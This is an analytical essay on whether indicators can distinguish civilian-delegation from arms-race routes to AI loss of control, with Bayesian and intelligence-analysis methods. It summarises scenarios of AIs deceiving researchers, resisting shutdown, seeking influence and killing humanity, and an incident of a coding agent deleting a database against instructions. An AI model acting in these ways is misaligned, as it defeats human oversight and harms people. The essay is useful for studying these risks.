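# Indicators that cannot tell a civilian route to AI loss of control from a military one

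## The two pathways and why people want to tell them apart

Loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what AI systems do against their intentions. Researchers consider it one of the gravest dangers of advanced AI, but those who take it seriously disagree about where it would happen. Some expect it in civilian life, as firms, public agencies and individuals hand AI systems more of their work and then more of their decisions. Others expect it in armed forces and intelligence services, where governments automate because they fear a rival state will do so first.

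The civilian-delegation pathway is the hypothesis that loss of control comes mainly from firms, agencies and individuals handing work and decisions to AI. The arms-race pathway is the hypothesis that it comes mainly from military and intelligence use of AI, sped up by rivalry between states. Supporters of each cite indicators, which are observable events or trends that they take as evidence for their view, such as a record-breaking data centre or a defence contract for an AI company. Whether an indicator favours one pathway depends on what each predicts, so judging the indicators requires setting out those predictions first.

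### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of loss of control differ widely. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard, loss of control has arguably already happened, when a coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. That incident falls far short of the definition in the International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts. Under that definition, AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

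Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of one definition. A deviation does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they adapt from an American national risk assessment. Bounded loss of control does great harm that people can still contain, at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The civilian and military pathways both lead to a state that is worse than bounded loss of control, because nobody can contain it any longer, but that need not end in extinction.

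Their scheme leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, which they judge too uncertain for their method. This omission matters because the most developed account of the civilian pathway describes gradual disempowerment. In that account, every AI system may do what its own operator asked, while their combined actions leave people with an economy and a government that they did not want and cannot change. If only the operator's instructions matter, this does not count as AI acting against people's intentions, and the comparison goes against the civilian pathway by definition, whatever the evidence. A fair comparison has to count what people at large want from the institutions they live under.

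### The civilian-delegation pathway

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this chain. It starts from the fact that present societies need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP. About 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the institutions' need for people may have more influence. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and grant them rights, even when no election is near.

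Once AI systems can do most cognitive work, a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. Managers let AI systems make investment decisions and choose suppliers, as well as do routine tasks. Firms pay only for computing power when they copy an AI system, and they owe no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Firms and workers anticipate this and stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which makes the switch to AI even more likely. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, household spending power shrinks too, and human wants have less influence on what the economy produces.

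The state changes next. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, like governments with large oil revenues today. Officials come to rely on AI to draft and interpret the law, until ordinary people cannot understand it without an AI system of their own.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to stop this, because each remedy relies on an institution that is weakening at the same time. If the state pays everyone an income from the proceeds of AI, people are no longer poor, but they depend on a state that does not need them. Companies that profit from AI can spend their money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in how society is run. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. No step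 requires a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots against anyone.

The chain's weak point is its length, because pressure to delegate has to outlast years of visible harm. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, doubts that a related outcome, a permanent underclass without work or political power, could survive in a working democracy. Voters of both American parties fear or dislike AI, and a government would have to respond if most of them were in economic pain. But Kulveit and colleagues expect democracy itself to erode. The disagreement is mainly about how long elections can force a government to respond, and less about economics.

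Kulveit and colleagues quote earlier versions of the idea. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will make institutions far better at getting what they can measure, which is not always what they want. A police force that rewards an AI system for fewer reported crimes may get fewer reports rather than less crime. Christiano added that training can also produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these could come to dominate an institution and then cause a sudden breakdown. Andrew Critch's "Production Web", which he and Stuart Russell described in 2023, provides an economic mechanism. Companies automate internally to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies for the same reason, until they form a closed loop that doesn't need people as workers or customers. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity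 gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

### The arms-race pathway

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the AI systems of a leading American company, OpenBrain, take over its research during 2027. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and cannot keep up, so its spies steal a model. Both governments come to believe that a small gap in AI now means a critical gap in military power soon afterwards. Meanwhile, OpenBrain trains its newest system, Agent-4, mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 ends up driven to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, with no concern for what people want.

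OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has lied to them. The company and senior defence officials must decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. In one ending of *AI 2027*, they press on. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and among policymakers, and the AI cites the race with China to gain an ever wider role. Once it has enough robots to do without people, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the government pools the country's computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI systems that people can monitor, and a small committee of humans keeps control.

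"Arms race", one of the five scenarios in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, describes another route to automated war. An American lab shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown software flaws by itself. The president starts a secret project with the three leading labs, known to only about 200 people. China merges its AI companies into a consortium with the government and later steals American models. In 2028 each country attacks the power supply of the other's data centres. China proposes a pause in military AI, and the United States refuses because it has no reliable way to verify one. By the time Chinese troops land on Taiwan, both sides have automated most of their command structures. Retaliatory strikes launch within seconds, and commanders defer to AI recommendations because human decisions take too long.

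In outline, leaders come to see AI as decisive in war and draw the labs into secret work. Neither side can check what the other is doing, so caution starts to look like a way to lose, and people leave more and more of the fighting and planning to machines.

The last step differs between the two stories. In *AI 2027* the AI has aims of its own and exploits the trust of the government that deployed it. In CFG's war scenario, "Arms race", the systems may be working as their designers intended, and people lose control through speed alone. That scenario also stops short of a permanent loss of control. It breaks off with a nuclear warning, and its alternative ending is a fragile truce under outside inspectors. The ending titled "Loss of control" belongs to a different scenario, "Take-off", in which AI systems first take over research, then office work, then the running of whole organisations. Anyone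 who cites "Arms race" as a forecast of lasting loss of control has to explain how the war would lead to it.

Rivalry between countries could even favour human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in command, because it would fear an enemy arsenal with no human officers.

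### Two kinds of race

Writers use "race" for both commercial and geopolitical competition. AI labs compete with each other for customers and investors, as do the firms that use AI. States compete over security and power, and only this competition is part of the definition of the arms-race pathway. Kulveit and colleagues write that competition between firms drives AI into the economy, while geopolitical competition is one of several reasons states adopt it.

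The difference matters in practice because a regulator who has planned only for a race between companies will miss a race between states, and vice versa. A pause in AI development, which Barak discusses, is one example. If governments forbid new models but let companies keep selling existing ones, the companies may compete harder than before for market share so that they are ahead when the pause ends. States under a similar agreement are instead tempted to push their research as close as possible to the agreement's threshold.

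People can also have more than one motive for racing. In *AI 2027*, the people who decide against slowing down fear China, but they would also lose a good deal of personal power by slowing down. A chief executive's use of the word "race" is therefore poor evidence of which contest is driving events.

### What the older scenarios assume

Seven of the best-known earlier stories of AI takeover, including Christiano's and Critch's, differ mainly in speed. Earlier stories do not divide neatly into civilian and military ones. In the fast stories, one or more AI systems become far more capable than people too quickly for anyone to react. These stories do not have to explain why society kept deploying dangerous AI, but they must assume a system capable enough to seize power without having any to begin with.

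In the slow stories, people give AI systems power bit by bit over years. The systems then need much less ability to take over, and in one of Christiano's versions they need none, because there is nothing left to seize. These stories must instead explain why so many companies and governments keep deploying AI after the warning signs appear. The usual explanation is competitive pressure, which has to be stronger when the harm is more obvious. "Production Web" requires more of it than Christiano's gentler version, in which life continues to look good for a long time. The slow stories also require that faults in AI systems be moderately hard to fix. There would be no disaster if engineers could fix them all, and a string of accidents would probably frighten people into stopping if engineers could fix none.

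Both pathways rely on the assumptions of the slow scenarios, even though capability grows very fast in *AI 2027*. In both, people hand over power under competitive pressure, but the pathways differ in who applies that pressure. Much of the story stays the same if generals replace managers. An army automates its command because a rival has done so, the systems perform well in tests, and their flaws appear only once they act without supervision.

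### Where the pathways overlap

The published scenarios mix the civilian and military pathways. In CFG's "Arms race", technology firms automate desk work from the start and organise their work around AI agents. By early 2027 in that scenario, entry-level programming jobs are disappearing and large firms are laying people off. Conversely, Kulveit and colleagues devote part of their argument to police forces, intelligence services and the military. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that replaces them with AI no longer has to worry about refusals.

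Fujimoto and Benz apply the argument from the civilian pathway to armed forces in an arms race. They expect military leaders to conclude that AI systems should replace human operators, because the systems are faster, may be cheaper, and not adopting them would look irresponsible. Operations then become too complex for meaningful oversight.

*AI 2027* combines the two pathways in sequence. The AI goes wrong inside a company, and rivalry with China then carries it into the armed forces. The scenario counts as an arms-race story because the decisive handover happens there, but someone classifying it by its first cause could reasonably put it elsewhere. An example from Barak moves from the civilian pathway to the military one halfway through. Job losses turn the public against AI and slow data-centre construction, so computing power runs short. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack, and the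 American government panics and restricts new models. From then on, only the labs and the national security agencies have the best systems. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

The two pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. An AI that escaped from its developers and took over by its own efforts would need neither widespread delegation nor an arms race. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Only one results in a large-scale war and only one in an economic disruption. The others include two engineered pandemics and two failures of critical infrastructure. Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, a combination of causes will be to blame. The probabilities of the two pathways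 therefore need not add up to 1, and a single piece of news can raise both. News favours one pathway over the other only if it changes their relative odds, and the likelihood ratio measures that change.

### What depends on the answer

If civilian delegation is the main danger, the response belongs mainly in ordinary law and administration. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and regularly measuring how much influence people still have. If the arms race is the main danger, treaties and inspection come first. Fujimoto and Benz want research into tamper-resistant ways to monitor the computing power behind military AI, and channels for governments to talk when a system fails. These tasks fall to different institutions, since a labour statistics office cannot examine a classified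 targeting system and arms inspectors have no role in overseeing insurance companies.

Some work is useful for both pathways. Stix and colleagues count both military systems and critical infrastructure as high-stakes settings, and their advice to give an AI system only the permissions its task requires applies to each. Barak makes a similar case for technical safety research. If every measure helped with both pathways, few people would need to tell them apart.

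Barak's central point is that a measure against one bad outcome can make another more likely. He is most concerned about the trade-off between control and distribution. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties keeps them from terrorists but also concentrates power. The same restriction would create a trade-off between the two pathways. It would slow delegation in business but leave the best systems running mainly in labs and security agencies, where Barak thinks failures are more likely to stay hidden. In his example, such a restriction comes just before the arms race.

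The reverse can happen too. A government that fears falling behind a rival has reason to hurry AI into its whole economy, and that adoption drives the civilian pathway. Kulveit and colleagues concede that if only some countries hold back to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

People trying to tell which pathway events are following often cite growth in computing capacity, rising spending on AI, jumps in AI capabilities, and partnerships between AI labs and governments. Two other signs are the removal of human review from military targeting and its removal from business and civilian government. Human review is the step at which a person must examine an AI system's output or planned action before it takes effect.

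## How to test whether an indicator separates the pathways

An indicator favours one pathway over the other only if it is more probable under that pathway. Anyone who cites an indicator therefore needs to estimate how likely it would be under the arms-race pathway and how likely it would be under the civilian-delegation pathway. Record-breaking data centres, for example, do not separate the two, because we would expect them just as much if companies were automating their offices as if states were racing to build military AI.

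### From an observation to new odds

To test an indicator, the analyst states the observation precisely, writes down its likelihood under each pathway, divides one likelihood by the other, and multiplies the prior odds by the result.

We can't assign a likelihood to a vague observation. "The military is taking over AI" fits some piece of news in almost any month, and two people can disagree for years about whether it has happened. "The defence share of American AI spending rises by at least five percentage points between 2026 and 2028" is precise enough to assign a likelihood to, because it either happens or does not. The wording also affects whether an indicator separates the pathways. Total AI spending and the defence share are calculated from the same budgets, but the pathways may lead to similar totals and different shares.

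The analyst should write down both likelihoods before looking at the data. Someone who already knows that the defence share rose will struggle to say honestly how surprising a fall would have been. Another reason, given by Pope and Jøsang (2005) in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, is that an analyst who does not yet know whether a piece of evidence is true is more likely to think about what it would mean if it were false.

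The last two steps apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

P(M | E) / P(C | E) = [P(M) / P(C)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | C)]

M is the arms-race pathway, C is the civilian-delegation pathway and E is the observation. P(E | M) is the probability of E if M is true. The odds of M to C after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | M) / P(E | C).

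This example uses illustrative numbers and treats the pathways as exclusive, although both could be true. An analyst starts with odds of 1:2 for the military pathway against the civilian one, which gives the military pathway a probability of 33%. Indicator A has a likelihood of 0.9 under both pathways. The likelihood ratio is 1, so observing A leaves the odds at 1:2, and A is non-discriminating. Indicator B has a likelihood of 0.6 under the military pathway and 0.2 under the civilian one. The ratio is 3, so observing B changes the odds to 3:2 and raises the probability of the military pathway to 60%. B is the useful indicator, even though it is less likely than A under both pathways.

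| What the analyst sees | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio | New odds | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A appears | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1:2 | 33% |
| A does not appear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1:2 | 33% |
| B appears | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3:2 | 60% |
| B does not appear | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1:4 | 20% |

How far an indicator moves the odds depends only on the ratio of its likelihoods. Likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 would move the odds exactly as far as 0.6 and 0.2. As Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi point out in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (2009), evidence that is improbable under a hypothesis can strongly support that hypothesis, as long as the evidence is even less probable under the rival. A high ratio does not by itself make a hypothesis probable. If the analyst had started with odds of 1:20, indicator B would have raised the probability of the arms-race pathway to only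 13%.

The absence of an indicator is evidence too. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, distinguish the value of an answer from the value of asking the question. To value a question, they take the likelihood ratio for each possible answer, invert it if it is below 1, and average the results, weighted by how probable each answer is. In the example, the analyst gives B a one-third chance of appearing. Its presence scores 3 and its absence scores 2, so looking for B has a value of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2, or about 2.3. Looking for A has a value of 1, the lowest possible score.

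A signal that is almost certain under both pathways can still be worth watching if it is slightly more likely under one of them. Suppose its probability is 0.99 under the arms-race pathway and 0.9 under the civilian one. Seeing the signal multiplies the odds of the arms-race pathway by only 1.1. The probability of not seeing it is 0.01 under the arms-race pathway and 0.1 under the civilian one, so its absence multiplies the odds of the civilian pathway by 10.

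Nobody knows these likelihoods, and a formula can make guesses look like measurements. This uncertainty matters more for some indicators than for others. If the likelihood of B is between 0.5 and 0.7 on the military pathway and between 0.1 and 0.3 on the civilian one, the ratio lies between 1.7 and 7, and the military share between 45% and 78%. If both likelihoods for A are between 0.85 and 0.95, the ratio lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the military share between 31% and 36%. Rough guesses are therefore often enough to show that an indicator does little to separate the pathways, but not to show exactly how well a good indicator separates them.

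Analysts can combine many indicators more easily by using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because they can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. In base 10, the logarithm of 1:2 odds is −0.30. Indicator B, with a ratio of 3, adds 0.48, which gives 0.18, the logarithm of 3:2 odds. An indicator with a ratio of 1/3 has a weight of −0.48 and would cancel B out. A non-discriminating indicator has a weight of about 0, and even a hundred indicators with a weight of exactly 0 add up to 0. Adding weights is valid only if each new likelihood takes account of the evidence already counted.

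### Reading evidence across the hypotheses

Intelligence analysts use a similar test, done with pen and paper. Richards Heuer developed it at the Central Intelligence Agency and described it in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought that most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. They usually find plenty of supporting evidence, but fail to notice that most of it also fits other explanations.

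In Heuer's method, the analyst makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, including assumptions and expected events that have not happened. The analyst works along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, before judging any hypothesis as a whole. Heuer compares evidence that fits every hypothesis to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The analyst moves such rows from the table to a separate list.

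Heuer uses invented evidence to illustrate the method with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein about his intentions fits every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack, so the analyst keeps them as evidence. The analyst then tries to disprove each hypothesis, checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, and names future events that would show the situation is taking a different course.

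Heuer also suggests considering whether to combine two hypotheses when little or no evidence separates them. Merging the two pathways would be a mistake even then, because the arms-race pathway calls for arms inspections and the civilian one for rules on automated offices. He also suggests noting how easily someone could conceal or fake each item of evidence. This matters especially for the arms-race pathway, since governments hide much of their military work.

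The weakest part of the method is its scoring. Heuer ranks hypotheses roughly by how much evidence counts against each, and gives far less weight to evidence in favour. Later versions add up the evidence against each hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one hypothesis fits four pieces of evidence very well and conflicts strongly with a fifth, while another conflicts mildly with one piece, fits one mildly, and the rest have no bearing on it. The sum ranks the second hypothesis first because it leaves out supporting evidence. It would also ignore an indicator with likelihoods of 0.9 under one pathway and 0.5 under the other if the analyst marked it as consistent with both, even though its likelihood ratio is 1.8.

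Heuer suggests replacing the marks with the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but only as an optional refinement. Analysts who skip this step may confuse that probability with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example in which an inspector detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Uranium enrichment would explain the gas, so the inspector concludes that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But oil companies use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas is fairly likely to be there even without a nuclear programme.

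Pope and Jøsang's formal version of the method makes this mistake harder to make. The analyst estimates how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false, and how probable the hypothesis was to begin with. Software then calculates how diagnostic each item is, so the analyst does not have to judge that separately. It uses subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs that also records how uncertain they are. If the evidence helps cause the hypothesised event, the analyst instead estimates how likely the hypothesis is with and without that evidence. A defence contract with an AI company could be a symptom of an arms race or one of its causes, so the analyst has to decide which kind of estimate to make.

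Experiments on Heuer's original method have been discouraging. Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes, given how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe. They trained half of the analysts in the method and told them to use it. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. The trained group's answers were also slightly further from the correct ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

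The trained analysts were much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with each characteristic's true usefulness, against 0.17 for the untrained group. The method apparently helped them to recognise diagnostic evidence, but not to turn it into a probability. The comparison may also understate the table's benefit, because 80% of the untrained group drew up a similar table without being told to, according to an analysis of the written work from the same experiment in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019).

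The method also failed to help when the evidence was vaguer and closer to what analysts usually get. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, giving them a background check and two informants of varying reliability for each case. The method did not make people's answers more coherent. Those who used it also gave worthless evidence, such as a claim as likely to be false as true, about 32% of the weight they gave to fully diagnostic evidence.

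All the participants, with or without the method, changed their minds too little. Karvetski and Mandel applied Bayes' rule to each person's own estimates of how reliable the evidence was, and the results averaged 33 percentage points from an even chance. The participants' answers, rescaled to add up to 100%, averaged only 13 points from it. This is a good reason to do the arithmetic explicitly, even with rough inputs.

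Wilcox and Mandel's (2024) *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* covered six experiments and found that the technique as a whole brings little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. Its practice of assessing each piece of evidence against every hypothesis is the part worth keeping for comparing the pathways. The likelihood ratio can replace its scoring.

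### The estimate people leave out

Psychologists have studied which likelihoods people choose to look up. In a 1982 experiment by Kern and Doherty, described by Doherty and colleagues, 65 advanced medical students had to diagnose a patient who had a fever and a rash caused by one of two fictitious diseases, which were about equally common. The students learned that 84% of people with disease A get a rash. They could then uncover one more figure, which could be the rate of rashes in disease B, the rate of fever in disease A, or the rate of fever in disease B.

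Only the rate of rashes in disease B completes the likelihood ratio. Each student did two such problems, and 11 of the 65 chose the matching figure both times. The researchers use the term pseudodiagnosticity for the error of treating a likelihood under one hypothesis as informative without knowing the likelihood under the other.

One possible explanation was that people wrongly assume the two figures must add up to 100%, which would make it unnecessary to look up the second. Doherty and colleagues tested this by telling 155 psychology students that the figures could add up to anything. In one version, the students tried to work out whether a friend lived on Street X or Street Y. The friend's house was brick and worth over $100,000, and 81% of the houses on Street X were worth that much. Across all versions, 45 students asked for the equivalent of the share of houses on Street Y worth over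 $100,000, 69 asked for a second fact about Street X, and 41 asked for a different fact about Street Y.

Another of their experiments resembles the way people argue about AI. Students learned that a creature was a "Glom" and not a "Fizo", saw how common each feature was in both groups, and had to pick four percentages to convince a sceptical colleague. One feature occurred in 92% of Gloms and 68% of Fizos, while another occurred in 41% of Gloms and 7% of Fizos. The second feature is stronger evidence, even though 92% looks more impressive, because it is nearly 6 times as common in Gloms as in Fizos, while the first is only 1.4 times as common. Of 62 students, 32 never chose both percentages for the same feature. Those who did choose such pairs mostly picked the two most diagnostic ones.

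People are better at choosing diagnostic questions when the comparison is laid out for them. In experiments by Skov and Sherman, also described by Doherty and colleagues, participants saw side by side the percentage of each of two kinds of creature that had each feature, then chose which features to ask about. They strongly preferred the most diagnostic questions. In another study, participants asked diagnostic questions only when the researchers named the alternative hypothesis. An argument about AI can apply these findings by naming the rival pathway and showing how likely the indicator is under each pathway, side by side.

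Crupi and colleagues dispute that these experiments reveal a bias. Someone who knows nothing about a hidden percentage can reasonably expect it to be around 50% on average. A first figure of 65% then raises the probability of its hypothesis from 50% to 57%. After that, a second fact about the same hypothesis can be the better choice, because a very low figure would sharply reverse the conclusion. They calculate that this second fact improves the chance of a correct answer by 8.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.3 for the matching figure for the other hypothesis.

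This is a strong defence of the students, but it does not justify the same habit in debates about AI. An analyst can get more than one further figure, and can estimate the missing likelihood from published scenarios. Guessing 50% can also be badly wrong. Suppose indicator A has a likelihood of 0.9 under both pathways, but an analyst uses that figure only for the arms-race pathway and guesses 0.5 for the civilian one. The ratio becomes 1.8 instead of 1, and the military share rises from 33% to 47% when it should have stayed the same.

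### What the hits of *AI 2027* show

The *AI 2027* scenario makes enough dated predictions for people to check it against events. Its authors did so in February 2026 in AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario and adjusted their expectations for the future accordingly. Progress on the measures they could quantify was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

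The scenario made predictions that could fail, and some did. It predicted that the best AI system would score 85% on a test of programming skill by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but AI Futures now think the gap was at most two months. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Other correct predictions are weaker evidence. A passage about how companies train their models to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out, and its authors concede that it was an easy prediction. It would have had a likelihood close to 1 under almost any view of the future.

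The grades are useful for their intended purpose of measuring how fast AI is progressing. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The grades are much weaker evidence of which pathway events are following. The measures include computing power, test scores, company revenue and how much AI speeds up research, and 7 of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power. Kulveit and colleagues' account of civilian delegation also requires AI systems that can do most cognitive work and companies that pay for them. If ten correct predictions were each as likely under that account as under *AI 2027*, together they would not change the odds between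 the two. They would still be strong evidence against the view that AI would stall.

*AI 2027* set out one set of predictions before the events, as the test requires. A fair comparison would have needed a second set from a civilian scenario, with the same dates and measures. The two endings of *AI 2027* also share the same story until the decision about whether to slow down, so no correct prediction about 2025 can favour one ending over the other.

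The forecasting company FutureSearch had contributed a slower forecast to the original AI 2027 project. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay AI systems that outperform the best programmers. In its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), FutureSearch compared the scenario with events that included a Pentagon contract, a dispute between the government and an AI company, and a model with strong hacking skills. It then moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031. This revision makes sense because FutureSearch's slower forecast had disagreed with the scenario about timing.

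FutureSearch also concludes that the later parts of the story have become more likely. That may be right, but the article names no rival scenario that would have made the same events less probable. Without one, the matches cannot show that events are following the military pathway in particular. Some of the matches are also loose. In the scenario, a lab sidelines individual staff who care about safety in 2027, and FutureSearch counts the government's treatment of an entire company in 2026 as a match. A reader who looks for matches after the event can usually find some, which makes the scenario seem to have predicted more than it did. FutureSearch admits it cannot measure how many details were right.

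China plays a major part in *AI 2027*, but FutureSearch saw little sign of this in the year's events and took that as evidence against China having a major role. This is the most relevant observation for choosing between the pathways. A quiet year from a rival state is less likely under the arms-race pathway, but still not very unlikely, because states hide their military programmes. If the likelihood of seeing so little were 0.5 under the arms-race pathway and 0.8 under the civilian one, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.6, and the military share in the earlier example would fall from 33% to 24%.

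## What evidence that fits both pathways can still show

A signal that is equally likely under both pathways leaves their relative odds unchanged, but it can still make each more probable. The two-hypothesis calculation cannot show this because it assumes that exactly one pathway occurs, so one can become more probable only if the other becomes less probable. In reality, people could lose control through both pathways or through neither.

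### Four hypotheses instead of two

As an illustration, suppose the chance that people lose control through civilian delegation only is 20%, through an arms race only 10%, through both 5%, and through neither 65%. For simplicity, "neither" means that people keep control, which ignores other routes such as an AI that escapes from its developers. The total chance of losing control is therefore 35%.

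Suppose a signal has a likelihood of 0.8 under each of the first three hypotheses and 0.4 under the last. The analyst multiplies each starting probability by the signal's likelihood under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all four, 0.54.

| Hypothesis | Before the signal | Likelihood of the signal | Product | After the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian only | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
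| Military only | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

If the signal appears, the chance of some loss of control rises from 35% to about 52%, while civilian-only stays twice as probable as military-only. With the "both" row added to each, the civilian pathway rises from 25% to 37% and the military one from 15% to 22%. Both increases come out of the probability that people keep control. If the signal does not appear, the chance of losing control falls to about 15%, and the two-to-one ratio is unchanged.

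If the likelihood of the signal in a world that keeps control is also 0.8, the probabilities stay the same, because the analyst multiplies each one by 0.8 and then divides by a sum of 0.8. If that likelihood is 0.1, the chance of losing control rises to 81%. If it is 1, the signal is mildly reassuring and the chance falls to 30%. The analyst therefore needs to estimate this likelihood to judge how the signal changes the chance of losing control, but not to compare the two pathways.

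That estimate can hide differences among the "neither" worlds. Suppose that in half of them AI progress stalls and the signal never appears, while in the other half AI advances under human control and the signal has a likelihood of 0.8. The average is still 0.4, and the chance of losing control still rises to 52%, but only because the signal rules out a stall. An analyst who already knew that AI was advancing should have started at 52% and learned nothing from the signal.

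### The zero-sum fallacy

Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2019), in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, found that people often dismiss evidence that two explanations predict equally well. They call this the zero-sum fallacy because people assume that evidence for one explanation must count against the other. *New paper shows how and why important evidence is ignored* (2019), a blog post about the research, gives a medical example. A test is positive for 90% of people with a serious disease, 90% of people with a harmless condition and 10% of other people. If 5% of people have each condition, a positive result raises the probability of each from 5% to about 25%. A doctor who ignored the result because it doesn't distinguish the two conditions would miss a fivefold increase in the risk of serious disease.

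The Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth* describes the three experiments. In the first, 49 people judged four scenarios. In one, a test for explosives had a 94% chance of being positive whether a woman called Ann had handled explosives or, as she claimed, a deck of cards. A positive result supports both stories, but people recognised this in only 40% of cases, and said about as often that they could not tell. They answered correctly over 80% of the time for negative results, which count against both stories.

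In the second experiment, 193 people also reported how confident they were. In one scenario, an athlete's drug test was equally likely to be positive after illegal steroids or after a soy drink containing a similar substance. Half the participants read a reminder that the athlete might have taken neither, which improved their answers only slightly. Those who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, so they apparently thought the test was irrelevant rather than being unsure what it meant.

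The third experiment, with 201 people, is the most relevant to AI indicators. Telling some participants how often the test gave a false positive made no meaningful difference. This is equivalent to telling an analyst how often a signal appears in a world where humans keep control of AI. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, people did slightly better when told that the two explanations could not both be true. This is odd because that instruction should make the fallacy more tempting, and the summary may have reversed the wording.

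Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. George and Madsen (2023), in *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision*, failed to reproduce the first experiment, but they tested only 16 people, too few for the failure to be strong evidence against the finding. They did find the fallacy among 53 people when they put the same logical problem in a different setting. It persisted in a third experiment, with 101 people, that added information about the sources' credibility, although credibility also affected people's reasoning.

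The error also appears when people estimate probabilities and see the evidence one piece at a time. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, based their experiments on an English case in which a couple was accused of harming their baby, who turned out to have a rare blood disorder. They told participants that both abuse and the disorder commonly cause bruises. In the first experiment, 127 people raised their average probability for the disorder only from 27% to 28% after learning of the bruises, far less than their own estimates implied. In the second, 93 people were told before every judgement that both causes might be present, or neither, but they still gave the bruises too little weight.

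### Choosing which evidence to collect

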